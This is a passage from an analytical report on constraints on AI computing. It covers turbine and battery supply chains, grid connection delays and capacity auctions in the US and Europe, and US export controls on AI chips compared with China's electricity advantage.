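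**Other turbine makers.** *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market because of the shortage. In October 2025, Doosan agreed to supply an American technology company with two 380-megawatt turbines by the end of 2026. According to a headline in ServerNews, it has since overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of turbines ordered in the United States. Both companies are in allied countries, so they reduce the concentration of supply without creating a new political risk. But their factories are much smaller than those of the three leaders, and their free production slots will soon run out if American orders continue.

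Chinese makers are further behind. Dongfang Electric has had its own 50-megawatt turbine in service since 2023, and Chinese engineers are testing one of about 300 megawatts. Tariffs and security rules would make either hard to sell in the United States, but buyers in Asia, Africa and the Middle East have fewer objections.

**Solar panels and batteries.** In a sunny place, panels produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so a constant gigawatt requires at least four gigawatts of panels, or about five after allowing for battery losses and short winter days. Covering 16 hours without enough sun also requires 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries. At $1 per watt and $125 per kilowatt-hour, the panels would cost $5 billion and the batteries $2 billion. This is $4.5 billion more than the gas plant, and fuel savings of about $190 million a year would take more than 20 years to repay the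 difference. The panels would cover over 100 square kilometres, and the site would still need gas generators or a grid connection to get through a cloudy week.

An AI company that paid the extra $4.5 billion to open two years earlier would depend on China for batteries. China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion cells and nearly all of the lithium iron phosphate cells that most large storage projects use. South Korean companies have begun making these cells in the United States, but they still buy much of the graphite and cathode material from China. The Chinese export rules suspended until 10 January cover some of these materials.

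This dependence is less dangerous than dependence on imported fuel. Batteries last about 15 years, so a campus that already had them could keep running during a ban on new cells, but it could not expand and would find failed units hard to replace. Building gas plants instead doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because AI campuses need some batteries anyway.

### Who controls the supply, and who waits longest

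For an American developer, large turbines are a bottleneck but not much of a geopolitical vulnerability. The main makers are in the United States, Germany and Japan, and each has factories in more than one country. None of these governments has an obvious reason to cut off the others. If one did, the developer could still buy from the remaining suppliers.

For America's rivals, the same companies are a chokepoint. The European Union restricted energy technology for Crimea after Russia annexed it in 2014, and Siemens had to explain itself in 2017 after discovering that four of its turbines had ended up there. Western makers stopped selling to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russian industry has struggled to replace their large turbines. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the United States and its allies have jurisdiction over this hub and have already used that jurisdiction against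 Russia.

The supply chain is more fragile upstream, where turbine makers depend on Chinese yttrium and a few foundries. A war over Taiwan could disrupt both supplies. China might refuse to license yttrium exports, and the American government can legally order manufacturers to put military work first, so the foundries might have to make blades for fighter engines before those for power plants. Shipping from Mitsubishi's main turbine factory, in western Japan, would probably be disrupted too. Existing turbines would keep running until they needed new blades, but new data center campuses would have to rely more on engines and fuel cells.

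Without a war, the main question is who gets the turbines. Data-centre operators make up only about 20% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas-equipment customers, but their share of the gigawatts ordered may differ, and utilities also buy turbines to serve data centres. Small utilities and poorer countries are in the weakest position because they can't easily pay a deposit in 2026 for a turbine that arrives in 2031, at a price 50% higher than a year before. Some governments do secure places in the queue, and GE Vernova's agreements in late 2025 included ones with Vietnam and with Taiwan, which needs gas plants partly to power its fabs. Countries that can't secure a place may burn coal for longer, or buy Chinese turbines, solar panels and batteries. The shortage could therefore expand China's market for power equipment, even though China has done little to cause it.

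## Grid capacity: how it decides where AI can be built

A developer with chips, transformers and money still needs a grid that can carry the load. In much of the United States and Europe, utilities now tell developers to wait several years for a connection, even where power plants are partly idle most of the time. Companies can ship accelerators almost anywhere, so they tend to build where the grid already has spare capacity.

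### Why a grid with spare electricity can be full

Power plants have to produce as much electricity as customers are using at every moment. Planners therefore size a grid for the highest demand of the year, the peak, and add a reserve for breakdowns and bad forecasts:

reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

For example, a grid might have 100 gigawatts of power plants, a peak demand of 80 gigawatts and a target reserve margin of 20%. Its average demand is about 42 gigawatts, so over a year the plants generate less than half of what they could. But with a 20% margin, they can support a peak of only about 83 gigawatts (100 ÷ 1.2). The grid therefore has room for three one-gigawatt campuses, and a fourth would leave its reserves below the target on the hottest afternoon.

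Local lines can reach their limit sooner. Suppose two lines, each able to carry one gigawatt, supply a town that uses 0.7 gigawatts. Together they have 1.3 gigawatts to spare, but operators must plan for either line failing, which would leave only 0.3 gigawatts to spare. A one-gigawatt data center campus would have to wait for a third line, even though the existing two could supply it in nearly every hour of the year.

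### From application to power

The table gives rough industry figures for an American site of several hundred megawatts.

| Step | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer submits the site, the load and a timetable, usually with a deposit | 1 to 3 months |
| Studies | Engineers model the grid with the new load and with each important line or transformer out of service, then design and price upgrades | 6 to 18 months |
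| Agreement | Developer and utility settle who pays and what guarantees the developer gives | 3 to 6 months |
| Upgrades | The utility gets permits, orders equipment and builds | 2 to 4 years for a substation, 5 to 10 for a long transmission line |
| Energising | Engineers test the protection systems and switch on the supply, and the site raises its load in stages | 1 to 6 months before the first servers run |

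The steps take three to seven years in total if no long new line is needed. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, told developers in 2024 that the largest new sites could wait up to seven years.

Construction takes most of the time, partly because of the wait for transformers, and it often runs late. The *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces the continent's reliability standards, counts nearly 900 transmission projects planned or under construction in North America. At least 390 have slipped from their original dates, and NERC names siting and permits among the most common causes of delay. Faster studies would help less than faster construction. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM Interconnection, which runs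 the largest American grid, proposed in November to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review. That could save some months, but the substation would still take years to build.

### Queues full of projects that may never exist

Applying for a grid connection costs little compared with building an AI campus, so developers often approach several utilities with the same project and build wherever they get power first. If ten companies each plan one one-gigawatt campus and apply in four places, utilities see 40 gigawatts of demand when at most ten will appear, and they can't tell which applications are real. Each withdrawal also changes the study results for projects further back in the queue, so engineers may have to repeat those studies.

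Ohio provides a rough measure of how inflated requests for grid capacity are. In 2025, the state's regulators made new data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they requested, for up to 12 years, whether or not they used it. Requests to the utility AEP Ohio then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the withdrawn requests may have been for real projects that went to states with easier terms, but many were probably for projects that were never going to be built.

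NERC tries to count only data centres that are past the speculative stage. Even so, in its latest long-term assessment it expects North America's summer peak demand to rise by 224 gigawatts over ten years, mostly because of data centres. The previous year's forecast was a rise of 132 gigawatts. NERC also finds that 13 of 23 areas could run short of supply. POWER Magazine lists PJM and Texas among those at high risk.

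These forecasts may still be too high. NERC notes that newer figures from PJM and Texas show some large projects being delayed or not materializing, while requests for later years keep growing. *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, Goggin and Wilson, 2026) finds less risk when new power plants, imports and demand are counted more completely, and argues that NERC double-counts some prospective demand. The review was written for four environmental groups, which have an interest in showing that grids can manage without old coal plants. But the law firm Foley & Lardner reports that slower connections have since led several areas to cut their forecasts, though total peak demand still rose by more than 11 gigawatts over the 2025 projections.

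The danger is mostly later in the decade. Skinner's *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* reports that NERC's assessment for the coming winter puts none of the 23 regions at high risk, although demand is rising in 21 of them.

### PJM: short of reserves at almost any price

PJM serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Its territory includes Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. In its capacity auctions, PJM pays power plants to be available in a future year and passes the cost to the companies that supply customers. In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced that its auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of the capacity it needs to limit supply emergencies to one in ten years. The previous auction also fell short, but no PJM auction before these two had done so.

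PJM secured enough capacity for a reserve margin of 14.7%, below the required 20%, according to OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*. The forecast peak in PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) is about 166 gigawatts, so the missing 5.3 percentage points amount to 8.8 gigawatts of power plants. PJM counts that as 6.8 gigawatts because it discounts every plant for the chance that it will fail when supply is tightest. PJM expects the shortfall to mean thinner reserves and more risk, but it doesn't predict blackouts.

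The auction price reached its cap of $325 per megawatt per day, up from about $29 four auctions earlier. New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement* reports that without the cap the price would have been $554.72, and as much as $776.69 around Chicago. A one-gigawatt campus would pay about $119 million a year at the capped price and $202 million at the uncapped one, and neither amount would deter an AI company.

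The price affects other customers more, because a shortage raises it for all the capacity in the auction. PJM bought 138,318 megawatts, so each extra dollar per megawatt-day adds about $50 million a year. PJM's independent market monitor attributes to data centres $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost, and nearly half of the $63.6 billion from the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

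In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) also blame PJM's own methods. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that its errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. If they are right, the true shortage may be smaller than the official one. The research firm they work for sells the rebuilt model to clients, which makes the estimate hard for outsiders to check.

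High prices have so far produced little new supply. The July auction included only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades to old ones. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) warns that the price cap can reduce investment, but a higher price would do little to shorten the wait for gas turbines. In August, PJM proposed a "backstop" auction to cover the shortfall. Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026) gives PJM's estimate that data-centre demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038, more than 40% of the grid's current peak demand.

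### Texas, Ireland and London

Texas has its own grid, with few links to its neighbours. By late 2025, large users had asked its operator, ERCOT, for about 226 gigawatts, more than two and a half times the state's record demand. NERC's forecast, as reported in GridBeyond's *NERC identifies resource adequacy risks to 2030*, includes only 45 gigawatts of large loads by 2030, which would still help raise the summer peak from 95 gigawatts in 2026 to 154 in 2035. A 2025 state law requires applicants for 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for a study and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. The fee would do little to deter speculators, so the disclosure rule probably matters more. The law also lets ERCOT cut the supply to new large loads in an emergency, which makes it easier to connect them before all the power plants they need are ready.

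Ireland's grid reached its limits earlier. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, and most of them are around Dublin. The grid operator, EirGrid, in effect stopped accepting new ones there until 2028. In December 2025, the Irish regulator set terms for connecting data centres again. A new site must have enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match its full demand, and must eventually meet 80% of its annual use from new Irish renewable projects. For most developers this will mean gas engines or turbines as well as wind and solar contracts. Ireland gets most of its gas by pipeline from Britain, so the policy relieves Dublin's grid but makes data centres depend more on imported fuel.

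In west London, data centres cluster along fibre-optic cables that follow the M4 motorway. In 2022, the Greater London Authority warned housebuilders in three boroughs that large new developments might have to wait until 2035 for electricity. The substations and cables serving those boroughs were full, although Britain had enough power stations. The problem has since become national. Ofgem, the energy regulator, said in early 2026 that developers were seeking 50 gigawatts for about 140 proposed data centres, more than Britain's peak demand of about 45. As in Texas, many of these projects will never be built.

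### What if data centres used less at the peak?

A grid is full for only a few hours a year, so a data centre that could cut its use in those hours might not need new power plants. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris et al., 2025), estimated how much new load could be added this way, using hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 areas that together account for about 95% of American peak demand. For each area, it treated the highest demand recorded in a season as the most the grid could supply in that season. It then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any demand above that limit as electricity the new users would have to do without.

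| Share of annual use given up | New load the grids could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Most of the cuts are partial. A cut of 0.25% of annual consumption equals 22 hours of use at full load, so spread over 85 hours it reduces use by about a quarter on average. The cuts grow faster than the load. Raising new load from 76 to 126 gigawatts increases the electricity given up from 1.7 to 11 terawatt-hours a year, so the last 50 gigawatts cause cuts equal to about 2% of their own consumption. An AI company would still usually rather lose 2% of its computing than wait several years for a connection without cuts.

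The estimate leaves out the limits of power lines. A campus behind a full substation cannot use spare power from plants elsewhere unless it also agrees to drop its load when a nearby line fails. In the example of the town with two lines, such an agreement would let the campus connect without a third. The method also assumes that a grid that met its past peak can safely do so again. PJM had the most room in the study, at 18 gigawatts for cuts of 0.5%, but it now lacks the reserves for the peak it already expects. Flexible campuses there would therefore have to cut their use more often than the study suggests.

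Temporarily reducing a data center's power use looks technically manageable, though the evidence is from small tests. In May 2025, the software company Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 Nvidia accelerators in Phoenix by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent work. A one-gigawatt campus has thousands of times as many accelerators. Its operator may have promised customers uninterrupted service, and air pollution limits may restrict how long it can run diesel generators instead.

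In 2026, the main question was whether regulators would accept flexible demand. In December 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale electricity markets, had ordered PJM to offer an interruptible service. JD Supra's *FERC’s New Order on Data Center Co-Location* explains that users who accept cuts in emergencies would pay no capacity charges, and PJM would not have to plan for their load. For a one-gigawatt campus, that could save most of the $119 million a year. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026), FERC also approved a conditional service for large loads in June 2026 in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States.

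PJM wanted to go further and impose cuts on large loads that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of this plan in October because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). Data centres can therefore volunteer to be flexible, but PJM can't yet count on enough of them to do so.

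### When many data centres switch off at once

Grid operators can use planned cuts in demand, but sudden ones are dangerous. In July 2024, a failed component on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Protection systems at about 60 data centres switched them to backup power, removing 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Voltage and frequency rose, and operators had to bring the voltage down. The grid stayed up, but a loss several times larger could trip power plants and spread.

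NERC has since issued its highest level of alert on such losses, requiring action from the industry, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*. It has also drafted standards for computing loads of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage lines (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

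Substations are a physical weak point. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and the utility needed almost a month to repair it. In March 2025, a transformer fire at a substation in west London closed Heathrow Airport for most of a day. Investigators traced the fire to moisture in a component that tests had flagged in 2018. Hackers can also cut power, as they did to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours in 2015. There is no well-documented case of a grid cyberattack shutting down a large AI site.

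### Who pays, and who decides

A data centre normally pays for equipment that serves only that site. Utilities have traditionally spread the cost of wider upgrades across all their customers, on the theory that everyone benefits from a stronger grid. But if a utility builds a line for a data centre that never opens, households pay for it over decades.

Utilities increasingly ask large customers for guarantees. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) says that in some agreements these cover the expected cost of energy for an initial term, often ten years. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt campus running continuously would use $438 million of electricity a year, so a ten-year guarantee would be about $4.4 billion, which few speculators could provide. But FERC commissioner Judy Chang warned that separately negotiated deals may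 not protect other customers well enough.

Large users can also lower bills by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours. Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that American states with faster-growing demand had generally seen smaller price rises over the previous five years, but many grids had spare capacity during that period. In PJM, where new demand now requires new plants, the auction results are better evidence of how large users affect bills.

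Responsibility is divided between the states, which regulate retail prices and decide where power plants and lines may go, and FERC, which regulates transmission. In October 2025, the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads. FERC responded in June 2026 by ordering the six regional operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules or change them. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) cites complaints that operators don't integrate large loads efficiently. The law firm White & Case points out that the orders don't cover parts of the country without such an operator, including much of the Southeast.

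FERC has been less willing to let operators turn data centres away. RTO Insider reports that it denied a complaint from PJM's market monitor that sought to establish PJM's authority to reject large loads. FERC said it was already considering the issues in other cases. PJM must therefore plan for large loads that it cannot refuse and mostly cannot force to cut back. Its backstop auction relies on states to keep the cost off household bills.

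Voters have begun to restrict data centres directly. On 3 November 2026, 41 local measures to do so were on ballots in ten states, by CNBC's count, and the industry lost nearly all of them, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. The news site Capital B found that opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Such votes add a risk for developers, who can spend years obtaining a grid connection and then lose the right to build. The results aren't a guide to national opinion, because measures reach the ballot where opponents have already organised.

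### Moving to another grid

American developers can often build in another state instead. Skinner reports that Atlanta has overtaken Northern Virginia as the country's largest market for data centres under construction. Moving within the country creates no foreign dependence, though it may use up the spare capacity of the grid there. Developers in Ireland or Britain have fewer alternative sites in their own countries.

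Some American companies also build abroad, for instance on the planned campuses in the Gulf. Grid delays are one reason, but host governments also offer money and want computing capacity of their own, and nobody has published a count of projects that left because they couldn't get a connection. A company that does leave for this reason gets electricity sooner, but it then needs the host government's continued consent, American permission to export the chips, and a site safe from attack. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March showed that such attacks can happen. Norway or Canada would be safer, but even a friendly host can run out of grid capacity, as happened in Dublin after Ireland had spent years trying to attract American data centres.

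## China's position: ample electricity, restricted chips

China is building power plants faster than any other country, but its AI developers struggle to get the best chips. The United States and its allies have spent four years trying to stop China from getting those chips and the machines that make them. American developers can buy the best chips but may wait years for electricity.

### How American rules reach chips made abroad

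On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. The chip limits covered processors that could both calculate and exchange data with other chips quickly. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. A year later, BIS closed this gap by dropping the data-exchange condition in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

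The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main limit in the 2023 rule was 4,800.

Most of these chips come from Taiwan and much of their memory from South Korea, so controls covering only shipments from the United States would have achieved little. The foreign direct product rule applies American law to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a factory that relies on American equipment. Almost every advanced fab uses American machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA. When BIS tightened the rule against Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips. A foundry that refused to comply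 could lose the spare parts and software that keep its fabs running.

In December 2024, BIS extended this approach to more foreign-made chipmaking machines and to HBM, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Samsung and SK Hynix therefore generally need American permission to send HBM from Korea to China. BIS said the rule was meant to impair the ability of certain countries and companies to produce advanced chips.

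The Netherlands and Japan have their own export controls on chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. Since 2023, it has also required licences to export the more advanced of ASML's immersion machines, which use longer-wavelength light than EUV machines and print through a film of water. Japan began controlling exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year.

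### What Nvidia may sell to China

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets Nvidia apply to sell China the H200, which dates from 2024, and weaker chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits in practice, because BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence for them. The rule took effect in January and was still the basic policy in early December. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so Nvidia can't use the rule to sell a weakened Blackwell designed for China.

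The seller has to meet several other conditions:

- The sale must not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from American customers.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each batch in the United States.

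Applicants must also list remote users from China and seven other places, so the procedure, like China's mineral licences, gives officials information about who depends on the product.

The US government charges a 25% duty on the chips when they enter the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The chips already have to come to the United States from Taiwan for testing, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

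Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips reached them at first. In July, the head of BIS told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China then began approving imports case by case. James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that the US was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Chips kept in Hong Kong would meet that condition, and American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

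By early November, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them to China in the previous quarter, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high.

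H200 sales are therefore possible under American law in December 2026, but Nvidia has no plans to make any.

### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips outside China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, explains that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence to receive advanced chips. But the subsidiary could rent computing time in someone else's data centre. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An export lawyer quoted in the article says the training may have happened in data centres abroad.

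A rule that took effect on 19 November targets these rentals. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Exporting the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also requires a licence, unless the buyer is American-owned.

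Rentals probably mattered much more to China than H200 sales. According to Technopolis News, the investment bank Jefferies estimates that the new rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. H200 sales at the latest quarter's rate would have brought in less than $10 billion. The difference between these figures overstates the importance of rentals, because some of the lost revenue would come from customers with no connection to China.

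### Making advanced chips without EUV

China's leading foundry, SMIC, makes AI chips mainly on a 7-nanometre-class process, a generation that TSMC brought to volume production in 2018. SMIC also has a finer process, which TechInsights identified in a Huawei phone's chip in late 2025, but it is less advanced than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

The difficulty is in lithography. The finest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

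line width = 0.3 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the range of angles from which the lens gathers light. An immersion machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and has a numerical aperture of 1.35, so it can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. A standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 0.33, can print lines about 12 nanometres wide. SMIC makes finer patterns without EUV by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects or misalignment.

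Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that a Huawei Ascend accelerator takes about eight months to make, from wafer start to finished package, compared with three months at TSMC for similar processes. An order that SMIC starts in December would therefore add nothing to China's computing power until around August.

Chinese toolmakers are trying to replace ASML's machines. SMIC began testing a Chinese-made immersion machine in 2025, according to the Financial Times. A Reuters investigation that December described a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted to produce chips with it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Until then, SMIC will mostly depend on machines that ASML has already delivered.

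### How many accelerators can China make?

Estimates vary because analysts have to infer yields and stocks that Chinese companies keep secret.

| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield on SMIC's 7-nanometre process | 20% | 40% | Different chips and dates, and no official figures |
| Cambricon's accelerators in 2026 | 300,000 to 350,000 | 500,000 | A bank's estimate of foundry output against the company's target |
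| Huawei's computing output as a share of Nvidia's | About 1% through 2028 | Just under 4% in 2026 | Whether Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM or can also use stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory |

The yield range comes from *China AI Chips*, an article by the consultancy ChoZan, which compares it with an industry standard of over 80%. That comparison is unfair to SMIC because Ascend dies are large. In the simple yield model for chips, a die of seven square centimetres, about the size of an Ascend die, would have a yield of only 50% even at a defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre. The estimate for Cambricon, Huawei's main Chinese competitor, is JP Morgan's, as reported in 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Cambricon's own target appears in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

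Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across its Ascend line, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Each 910C contains two dies. A 910C's peak speed is about 80% of an H200's, so the chips reportedly sitting in Hong Kong could do more computing than all the 910Cs planned for the year.

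SMIC's wafer capacity is probably not the main obstacle to making more Ascend chips. A wafer has room for about 75 dies of seven square centimetres. At yields of 20 to 40%, Huawei's plan for 1.6 million good dies a year would take 4,400 to 8,900 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, from 2025, forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. Huawei would need at most 15% of that, even at the lowest yield. Phone chips and other AI companies need some of the rest, and JP Morgan is more cautious about SMIC's output.

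Memory is harder to get. A 910C carries eight stacks of HBM, so 600,000 accelerators need 4.8 million stacks. The 910C has used stacks from SK Hynix and Samsung. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November 2026. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has been working on HBM. Huawei now ships accelerators with HBM under its own brand, but Downing found no named source for that memory. Tom's Hardware credited it to a partnership with CXMT.

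Epoch AI also concludes that HBM is the main limit on Huawei's production. It expects the shortage to narrow by 2030 as Chinese output grows, but it expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's.

In September, Huawei announced that the training version of its next accelerator, the Ascend 960, would arrive three quarters ahead of schedule, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). It also admitted that it could not keep up with demand. A new design relieves a memory shortage only if it needs less memory for the same work.

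### China's advantage in electricity

The figures below come from China's National Energy Administration, the US Energy Information Administration and the IEA.

| 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity added | About 540 gigawatts | 53 gigawatts |
| Growth in electricity use | About 500 terawatt-hours | About 90 terawatt-hours |
| Total electricity use | About 10,400 terawatt-hours | About 4,200 terawatt-hours |

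The tenfold difference in new capacity overstates China's lead. About 80% of the Chinese additions were solar panels and wind turbines, which run at full power for only a small part of the year. The American figure leaves out small rooftop systems but includes batteries. Growth in electricity use is a better comparison, and China's is between five and six times America's. In a single year, China's consumption rose by slightly more than the 485 terawatt-hours that all the world's data centres used.

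China also makes most of its own grid equipment and has about 60% of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity, according to industry estimates. Chinese customs data show that its transformer exports rose by more than a third in 2025 to about 65 billion yuan ($9 billion), even as the country expanded its own grid. State Grid, China's largest grid company, plans to invest 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030. A Chinese developer therefore doesn't have to wait behind American utilities for a transformer, and it can rely on coal and renewable power if gas turbines are scarce.

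Much of the spare electricity is in the north and west, far from the coastal cities where most users live. The distance matters little for training models, but it is a disadvantage for some services that need to reply instantly. Coal still provides more than half of China's electricity, so the extra computing causes more pollution than one would expect from the solar figures.

### Can electricity make up for weaker chips?

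Suppose a cluster of American chips uses one gigawatt, and Chinese chips need k times as much energy for the same computation. An equally powerful Chinese cluster needs k gigawatts, so

extra power = (k − 1) gigawatts

extra cost per year = (k − 1) × 8.76 million megawatt-hours × price per megawatt-hour

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 910C accelerators, draws about 560 kilowatts and performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. Nvidia's GB200 rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 145 kilowatts and performs 180 quadrillion. Huawei's system therefore needs about 2.3 times as much power for the same computing speed. The ratio will be different for newer Huawei and Nvidia chips.

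In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that some Chinese provinces were subsidising electricity for data centres that use domestic chips, bringing the price down to about 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour. American industry pays about 9 cents on average.

| k | Extra power | Extra electricity per year | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 gigawatts | 4.4 terawatt-hours | $245 million |
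| 2.3 | 1.3 gigawatts | 11.4 terawatt-hours | $638 million |
| 4 | 3 gigawatts | 26.3 terawatt-hours | $1.47 billion |

At k = 2.3, the Chinese cluster's electricity bill is about $1.13 billion a year, compared with roughly $790 million for the American one. The difference is small next to the tens of billions of dollars the campus costs. If k were 1.6 or less, China's lower electricity price would fully offset the cluster's inefficiency. China can also supply the power, since one year's growth in its electricity use equals the consumption of about 25 of these 2.3-gigawatt clusters.

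But the chips for even one would be very hard to find. A gigawatt runs about 6,900 GB200 racks, ignoring cooling, and matching their speed takes about 1.6 million 910Cs. That is more than two and a half years of production at the rate Huawei planned for 2026. The limit is

computing power = the smaller of (power ÷ energy per operation) and (number of chips × speed of each chip)

All 600,000 planned 910Cs would draw only about 0.9 gigawatts and provide 38% of the American cluster's computing power. Without more chips, extra electricity would add almost no computing power, even if it were free.

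Running the chips faster is a poor use of electricity. A higher clock speed needs a higher voltage, so power rises roughly with the cube of the speed. Doubling the power would make each chip at most 26% faster (2^(1/3) = 1.26), even if it didn't overheat and its memory could keep up.

Huawei instead links large numbers of accelerators in what it calls SuperPods. The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, describes this as part of the company's effort to narrow the gap with Nvidia. Linking many chips compensates for the weakness of each one, but it uses more chips and more memory. China could also make accelerators on older processes, for which it has many more fabs, and accept a higher k, but these accelerators would still need fast memory. China's electricity will become a bigger advantage if its HBM production grows enough that power,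 rather than the number of chips, limits its clusters.

### Do the controls preserve a lead or help China catch up?

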